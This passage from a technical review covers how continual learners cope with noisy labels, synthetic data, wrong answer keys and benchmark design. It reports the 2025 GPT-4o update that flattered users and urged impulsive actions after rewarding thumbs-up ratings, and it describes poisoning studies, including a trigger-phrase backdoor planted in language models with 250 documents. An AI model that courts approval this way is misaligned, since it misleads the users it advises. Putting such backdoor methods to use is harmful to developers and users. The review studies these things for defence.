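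Having the damaged model criticise its own answers made them worse. After six rounds of criticism from a stronger model, it skipped reasoning at a normal rate again, although the stronger model was also supplying some of the reasoning.

The paper calls the decline persistent, which is fair for the amounts of clean text it tested. But two million tokens is very little for a model of this size, and part of the remaining gap comes from training on Twitter text in general. As with test-time adaptation, a company could also go back to the model it saved before training on the junk.

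### When models train on model output

Web text increasingly includes text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied the extreme case, in which each generation of a model trains mainly on the previous generation's output. They name three sources of error: a finite sample misses rare things, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure has its own biases.

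Sampling error alone can make successive models lose words. Suppose a dialect word appears in one sentence in 1,000, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of them contains the word is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. If that happens, the next model gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. If the word survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. Common words can also disappear over enough generations, and in this simple setting the process stops only when a single item is left.

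In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model, on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations for the whole training set. Each later model trained on the continuations written by the one before it. Performance got worse over the generations when no original text was kept, but dropped only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text. Later generations mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but they also wrote some strange sentences that it would never have produced.

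Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data on the web accumulate alongside the old. They trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a set of simple children's stories. The error on the original kind of story kept rising when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

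A simple model shows why. Each generation fits a linear formula with $d$ features to $T$ examples, then uses it to write new labels for the same inputs, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $c=\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$, which is the error of the first model. After $n$ generations the expected error is

$$c\,n\ \text{ if data are replaced,}\qquad c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c\ \text{ if they accumulate.}$$

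If each generation's data replaces the old data, the noise of every generation adds to the error in full. If the data accumulates, the batch from generation $i$ is only $1/i$ of the total, so its noise moves the formula $1/i$ as far and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of $c$. In the middle row, a larger synthetic set replaces the old data each time, to match the size of the accumulated data.

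| | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| Replace with a growing set | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Accumulate | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Adding more data slows the growth in error, but only keeping the old data stops it. The three strategies ranked in the same order in the language-model experiments. Keeping the old data worked less well for a type of image generator trained on faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

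Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and showed that researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. An error of 1.64 times the original counts as collapse if the term means any loss at all, but not if it means growth without limit. In that graph, an image generator's error had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse, and another took it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

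The definitions also explain much of the apparent conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which proves that mixing in real data doesn't remove the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. That paper measures harm against an equally large set of only real data, but a developer who has run out of real text has to choose between a mixture and a smaller real set. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which is more relevant to that choice, found that in a single round of large-scale training, the right kind of synthetic text in the right proportion brought substantial benefits, although textbook-style synthetic text showed some of the patterns of collapse.

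Schaeffer and colleagues regard full replacement as unrealistic but take the loss of rare material seriously. That loss would most affect people whose language is already scarce online. *Position* (2026), on communities with few digital resources, argues that generated text can easily swamp a small body of real writing, and that automatic filters may remove authentic but unusual language along with synthetic text. The filters in Self-Purified Replay made a similar mistake with unusual pictures.

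Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a new model from scratch in every generation and stored all the data, so their reassuring results may not carry over to a continual learner. A learner with a 500-place buffer filled by reservoir sampling can't store everything, and after ten equally large generations only about 50 of its places would hold original data. Reserving places for real examples is an obvious precaution, and the OPT-125m result suggests that even a modest share helps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists a high enough ratio of real data among the main remedies, along with accumulation and regularisation that adapts during training.

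### Learning from users' corrections

Corrections from users introduce ordinary label noise. *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* considers a system that predicts a category, is told by a person what the answer should have been, and learns from the reply. Its method, RiCL, uses a 7-billion-parameter language model to identify the relation that a sentence expresses. The sentences come from two standard datasets, Tacred and FewRel, and are presented in ten successive tasks with blurry boundaries.

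RiCL sorts each correction by its margin, which is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin suggests that the label is wrong. RiCL checks the margin when an example arrives and again after training on a batch. It puts the example in a clean or a noisy replay buffer if the two checks agree, and discards it if they disagree. The model learns from the clean examples by raising the probability of the given label over plausible alternatives. It learns from the noisy examples without using their labels, through contrastive training on slightly reworded copies of each sentence.

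| Accuracy on Tacred | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, task by task | 64.7 | 59.7 |
| Random replay with JoCoR, a noisy-label method | 73.0 | 58.4 |
| RiCL | 82.7 | 79.6 |
| Training on all tasks together, no defence | 83.6 | 77.2 |

RiCL still reached 74.0% at 50% noise. At 40% noise, one set of results gives 79.6% and another gives 78.7%. On FewRel, it lost only one point between 20% and 40% noise. These results are among the strongest for any continual learner with noisy labels, and they suggest that pre-training gives a large model enough knowledge of language to detect many errors.

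It is less clear that the filter explains RiCL's lead. Removing it lowered accuracy on Tacred from 82.7% to 81.2%, and removing either of the other two parts lowered it by even less. The best competing combination scored 74.3%, so RiCL keeps most of its lead when any one component is removed.

The human feedback was also simulated, by adding symmetric noise to correct labels. The experimenters note that their filter is tuned to that kind of noise. Real users' mistakes would be less random, and *EARL* helped much less with human errors than with random ones.

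### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the answer key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, studied what happens when the key is wrong. The training algorithm compares each solution with the others for the same problem. If $r_k$ is the reward for solution $k$, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the solution's *advantage* is

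$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\mu}{s},$$

with a tiny constant added to $s$ so that it is never zero. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the correct answer is 12, the answer key lists 15, and the model writes eight solutions. If none of them ends in 15, every reward and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang and colleagues call this *inactive* noise. If two solutions end in 15, the mean reward is 0.25, those two get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six, including any correct ones, get −0.58. This is *active* noise, which trains the model to make the mistake. A misprint in the key will usually be inactive noise, while a wrong answer that comes from a common algebra mistake is likely to be active. In image classification, by contrast, every wrong label pushes the model towards a wrong class.

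They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 problems. For inactive noise, they replaced answers with strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers that the model had just produced. The table shows average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, on which the model averaged 24.8 before training.

| Wrong answers | Inactive, no remedy | Inactive, with refinement | Active, no remedy | Active, with refinement |
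|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Training on 90% inactive noise without a remedy still added 11 points, but much of the improvement from this kind of training apparently doesn't depend on correct answers. A method that ignores the answer key and rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own solutions scored 36.9, and training with the key at 50% noise did no better.

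The remedy in the table is *online label refinement*. Yang and colleagues noticed that early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate at about the same rate on problems with wrong keys as on those with correct ones. What it learned from the correct keys carried over. Later, the problems with wrong keys fell behind. The method uses that early period as follows:

1. Train normally for the first few passes, recording the most common answer to each problem and the share of solutions that give it.
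2. Replace the key with the most common answer if that share has been rising and if the same answer has also been the most common one over the whole record.
3. Otherwise keep the original key, and check again on the next pass.

With 50% active noise, over 90% of the answers that passed both tests were correct, and dropping either test reduced that accuracy by about 20 points. On a set of 4,000 problems, the gains were still 3.6 points for active noise and 5.6 for inactive noise. In the table, though, the score with refinement was higher at 50% active noise than at 30%, so differences of two or three points may well be due to chance.

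With 50% active noise, the small-loss criterion, which selects low-loss problems, gave a score of 18.1, worse than before training. In reinforcement learning, a low loss often means that the model's solutions to a problem were all right or all wrong, and such problems provide no training signal. Filters designed for image labels therefore can't simply be reused in reinforcement learning.

These experiments are one-off training runs that repeat the same problems over many passes, so they provide little evidence about forgetting. Refinement also depends on the model being right more often than it makes the particular mistake in the answer key. The theory assumes this from the start. If the model and the key share a misconception, the wrong answer will be common, stable and rising, and the method will keep it.

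### A biased signal in a deployed model

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it favoured pleasing users over giving good advice. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

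An invented example shows how a useful signal can tip the balance. Suppose that the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users approve of the frank answer 60% of the time and the flattering one 90%. If the ratings make up a share $v$ of the total reward, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1-v)+0.9v>0.8(1-v)+0.6v,$$

which is when $v$ exceeds 40%. Below that share, the ratings do no visible harm. Above it, training pushes steadily towards flattery, and collecting more ratings only measures the 60% and the 90% more precisely. Random misclicks would average out over millions of users, but a shared preference for agreement doesn't.

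The error here was to treat approval as a measure of quality, and it is not clear that any of the defences against noisy labels would have caught it. A filter for inconsistent or surprising feedback would remove little, because people who enjoy a compliment give honest and predictable ratings.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update with a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage, so the trial measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. The update also did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it. The company has since said that such concerns can block a release.

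The account is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't measure how much each change contributed. The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model used memory, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The case is therefore stronger evidence about the risk of combining changes that engineers have tested only one at a time than about thumbs-up ratings in particular.

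Releasing updates in batches limited the damage because OpenAI still had the previous version and restored it in about a day. A model learning continuously from ratings might have drifted towards flattery with no single release to withdraw. ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user between conversations, is closer to continuous learning. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring old parameters doesn't by itself erase those stored details.

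## How should the robustness of a continual learner be tested?

OpenAI's automated tests missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update, and experiments on continual learning have similar gaps. Most of these experiments take a small set of clean images, add random errors at a constant rate, and split the set into artificial tasks. A method can do well in such a test and still fail on data from a wearable camera.

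### Random errors at a constant rate

*UFO* (2026), which proposes a method for continual learning on networks of linked items, follows the usual design. It randomly corrupts 0%, 15% or 30% of the training labels but leaves the labels clean in the test data and in the validation data, which researchers use to choose a method's settings.

Clean test labels are essential, because a model scored on wrong labels gets credit for repeating the annotators' mistakes. Testing with random errors in the training labels is harder to justify. *EARL* gained 18 points with random (symmetric) errors but less than 4 with human errors, so a test with random errors alone would have overstated its benefit more than fourfold. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) offers a more realistic alternative, in which wrong labels arise from several kinds and strengths of image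 corruption. It is meant to improve on PL-IDN, a widely used benchmark that exists only for CIFAR-10.

A test can also easily vary the rate of wrong labels over time. *TimeLAVA* (2026) tests methods for finding wrong labels in time series by flipping labels in random, periodic, falling or rising patterns with the same average rate. It doesn't test a continual learner, but the same patterns would work in a continual stream.

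Small image sets also produce short streams, which can end before a slow failure appears. CoTTA, the test-time adaptation method, did much better than an unadapted model on one benchmark but worse than the unadapted model on another that was ten times as long.

Noise can affect the data a learner trains on, the data it encounters afterwards, or both. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that improve through experience, separates these cases by pairing clean and noisy learning with clean and noisy evaluation. For the camera, training in fog and testing on clear images would show how the fog affected learning. If the test images were foggy too, the result would also reflect how hard foggy images are and how much the learner gained from practising on them.

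### Settings chosen on data that nobody would have

Researchers often run a method over a whole stream many times, keep the settings that worked best, and report the score on that same stream. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) points out that this breaks the rule of a single pass over the data. A camera company couldn't choose a learning rate this way for a model it is about to deploy, because it doesn't yet have the data the model will learn from.

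Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, measured how much this practice overstates methods' performance. In one experiment, they tuned nine methods on a stream of 100 ImageNet classes, trying 30 random combinations of settings with five class orders each. They applied each method's best settings unchanged to a second stream of 100 other classes. On the tuning stream, newer methods generally beat older ones, as their papers had reported. On the second stream, recent methods such as FOSTER and MEMO fell well below older ones such as WA and PODNet. The most dependable method was DER, from 2021, although it makes the network larger with every task.

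These experiments did not include noise. Defences against wrong labels have further settings, such as *EARL*'s cut-off, whose best value depends on the noise rate. The scores of these defences could therefore drop even more on a new stream.

A deployed system would also have to choose its settings on noisy labels. If a share $\eta$ of the validation labels is wrong at random among $K$ classes, a model with true accuracy $a$ will agree with a share

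$$a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\frac{\eta}{K-1}$$

of them. With ten classes and 40% noise, models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would score about 49% and 43%. The better model still wins on average, but detecting the difference takes about four times as many images.

Labeling mistakes do more damage to a test when the training and test labels share them. Suppose annotators label every half-hidden truck "car" in both sets, and such trucks make up 10% of the test images. A model that names everything correctly scores 90%, while a model that has learned the annotators' mistake but is otherwise correct scores 100%.

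*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), which studies one-off rather than continual training, reports three accuracies for each method. These are the best test accuracy at any point in training, the average test accuracy over the last few passes through the data, and the test accuracy at the point where accuracy on noisy validation labels peaked. Only the third reflects a choice that a hospital with noisy labels could make.

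### Where one task ends and the next begins

Most continual-learning benchmarks are existing datasets that researchers have split into pieces. Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *CLEVA-Compass*, cite evidence that a learner can produce entirely different results depending on whether it is told when a new task begins. They propose a standard chart on which researchers state such assumptions.

A natural stream also has to be divided into tasks, and the choice of divisions can change which method performs best. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (Filat, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) used 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider. A network had to predict a measure of connection length for each of 100 internet addresses, ten minutes ahead. The stream, the network and the training budget stayed the same, and only the task length varied, between 9, 30 and 44 days.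 Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so weekdays line up with the tasks in the same way for all three.

The table shows the average squared error and forgetting (here, the rise in error on old tasks). Both are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

| | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
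| Plain training | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

Testing only short tasks can mislead, because the ranking of methods changes with task length. With 9-day tasks, there is almost no forgetting, plain training does as well as any other method, and EWC does worst. With 44-day tasks, plain training forgets the most and EWC has the lowest error.

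Comparisons between methods within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns. Filat and colleagues rescaled the target by its maximum in each task and took the test data from within each task, so the three cuts differ in both scale and test data. They also don't report how much results vary between runs, and EWC's lead over LwF at 44 days is tiny.

They propose a check that moves each task boundary by up to a day and measures how much the differences between tasks change. It requires no training. By this measure, the 9-day cut was the most fragile and the 44-day cut the most stable. They did not train models on the shifted tasks, so it is unclear whether the check predicts unstable results.

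Scoring a learner continuously avoids task boundaries but can overrate the learner when consecutive examples share a label. A common measure, *online accuracy*, tests the model on each new example just before training on it. If a camera films one truck for 300 frames, a program that repeats the previous label will be right on 299 of them. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) instead tests the model on examples slightly further ahead, at the smallest gap where the labels no longer correlate with those the model has just seen.

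### Why a low forgetting score can mislead

Forgetting scores can fall as label noise rises, as Cao and colleagues observed, because a model that has learned little can't forget much.

Suppose two copies of a network learn to recognize vehicles and then street furniture, one from correct labels and the other from very noisy ones.

| | Correct labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, just after learning them | 90 | 40 |
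| Vehicles, at the end | 72 | 28 |
| Street furniture, at the end | 88 | 42 |
| Average accuracy at the end | 80 | 35 |
| Forgetting | 18 | 12 |

Measuring only forgetting makes the noisy labels look helpful. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) divides the accuracy lost by the accuracy first reached, which gives 20% for the network trained on correct labels and 30% for the one trained on noisy labels. This reverses the misleading result here, but a network that learned nothing can still score zero.

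It is safer to report forgetting together with *learning accuracy*, the average accuracy on each task just after learning it, as defined in *New Insights for the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning* (2023). If accuracy on each old task was highest just after the network learned it, then for $T$ tasks

$$\text{average accuracy}=\text{learning accuracy}-\frac{T-1}{T}\times\text{forgetting}.$$

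The two networks have learning accuracies of 89% and 41%, so the noise lowered accuracy by 48 points through poorer learning, while reduced forgetting raised it by 3. With a run on correct labels for comparison, this calculation shows whether a defence should protect old knowledge or improve the learning of new tasks.

A single combined score hides that distinction. Cao and colleagues combine accuracy on new tasks, accuracy on old tasks and forgetting into one number, $S$. By their formula, EWC trained on clean labels scored 57.9 on CIFAR-10. Removing all 14.5 points of its forgetting would have raised that only to 59.8. A perfect learner would score 83 with five tasks and 91 with ten, so $S$ scores can't be compared between streams with different numbers of tasks.

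Averages over old tasks can also hide a loss. A network that loses 10 points on one old task and gains 10 on another has an average forgetting of zero. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that the usual measures mix such gains with real forgetting. Some forgetting is desirable. Once the city has reclassified electric scooters as mopeds, a test that still uses the old label counts the correct answer as an error.

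### Accidents and attacks

The noise discussed so far is accidental, whereas *poisoning* means deliberately corrupting training data to make a model fail. Mucllari and colleagues treat it as a separate problem from label noise and input noise. An attacker has repeated opportunities to poison a continual learner. *PACOL* (2023) reports that deliberate label changes do significantly more damage in continual training than in offline training. A replay buffer adds to the danger because corrupting it once affects every later update, as *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out.

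*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) studies an attack that makes a network forget its earlier skills. The attacker, who has a copy of the model, makes small changes to the images the network learns from in its newest task. The paper compares these changes with random noise of the same maximum size, using five regularisation methods on three datasets. At the smaller size tested, random noise never added more than 3 points of forgetting, while the crafted changes added up to 24. At three times that size, random noise also did real damage, though the crafted changes were usually still worse.

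A test with random noise estimates the average harm from random errors, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose a buffer holds ten images of each of 50 classes, one of which is hydrants, and ten of its 500 labels are wrong. If the errors fall at random, the hydrant class will have 0.2 wrong labels on average. An attacker could mislabel all ten hydrant images, and the buffer's purity would still be 98%. One confused annotator could do the same, so it makes sense to test concentrated errors even where nobody expects an attack.

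A very small amount of poisoned data can be enough to compromise a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, three for each of 24 set-ups. They planted documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the effect. Fine-tuning experiments gave a similar result. In a related attack, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

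For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a random sample of 10,000 documents would have a 1.6% chance of including even one poisoned document. Ordinary accuracy tests would also miss the problem, because the models behave normally without the trigger phrase. Resistance to poisoning therefore needs separate tests in which people try to make the learner fail.

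### Comparing methods at equal cost

Defences against noise can make training much slower. Cao and colleagues found that training on a single task took about 40 seconds with an ordinary continual learning method, 700 with CNLL and 20,000 with Self-Purified Replay. A fair comparison would give the ordinary method the same amount of time, perhaps to train a larger network.

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) gave methods equal compute budgets and found that simple replay beat every more elaborate method it considered. It tested general continual-learning methods, so the result doesn't show that noise filters waste computation. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) keeps compute equal with and without replay by replacing some new text with old text. With a budget of 100 billion tokens and 5% replay, the model trains on 95 billion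 new tokens and 5 billion old ones.

### A test protocol

Suppose a team has 18 months of video from the wearable camera, with labels from ordinary annotators, about 5% of them wrong. It could test a continual learner as follows:

1. **Split by time.** Choose all settings on months 1 to 6, using only the noisy labels, and leave them unchanged for months 7 to 18. If the method needs task boundaries, try weekly, monthly and quarterly ones, but score every version on the same months.
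2. **Set aside a clean audit sample.** Reserve some whole hours from each month, so that training never includes near-copies of the test images. Have trained annotators check 400 varied images from those hours. Each month's sample first tests the learner on the future and later tests its memory. If the meaning of a label changes, update the old samples to match.
3. **Apply a noise schedule.** Add errors to the training labels of months 7 to 18 according to the table below, imitating the confusions that the audit found. Include a run with no added errors. Repeat each run with several random draws of the errors, using the same draws for every method.
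4. **Include three baselines.** One is a model frozen after month 6. Another is a model retrained every three months on all the data so far, and the last is plain replay with a randomly filled buffer.
5. **Equalise the cost.** Give all the learners that update the same total computation, counting the time spent on filtering, and give the replay methods equal storage. Report the extra storage that retraining needs.
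6. **Report every month separately.** Give learning accuracy on new classes, accuracy on the following month and accuracy on each earlier month.

| Schedule | Wrong labels in months 7 to 18 |
|---|---|
| Constant | 20% |
| Rising | 5% to 35%, in a straight line |
| Falling | 35% to 5%, in a straight line |
| Burst | 10%, but 50% for three months |

All four schedules average 20% noise, so differences in results between them come from the timing of the errors. The settings were tuned on months with about 5% noise, so the test also shows how well a method performs at a noise level it wasn't tuned for.

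With 400 independent images, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Labeling that many each month would cost $60 at 15 cents per image, the cost of CLEAR's labels, though trained annotators would charge more. The sample is too small to measure accuracy on each class every month. With 20 equally common classes, each would have 20 images and a margin of about 18 points, so the team should combine several months of samples before judging rare classes.

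Monthly results matter because a yearly average can hide bad months. A learner that scores 80% every month has the same yearly average as one that scores 90% for nine months and 50% for three. If a model that is never updated scores 75% throughout, the second learner does worse than that model in those three months.
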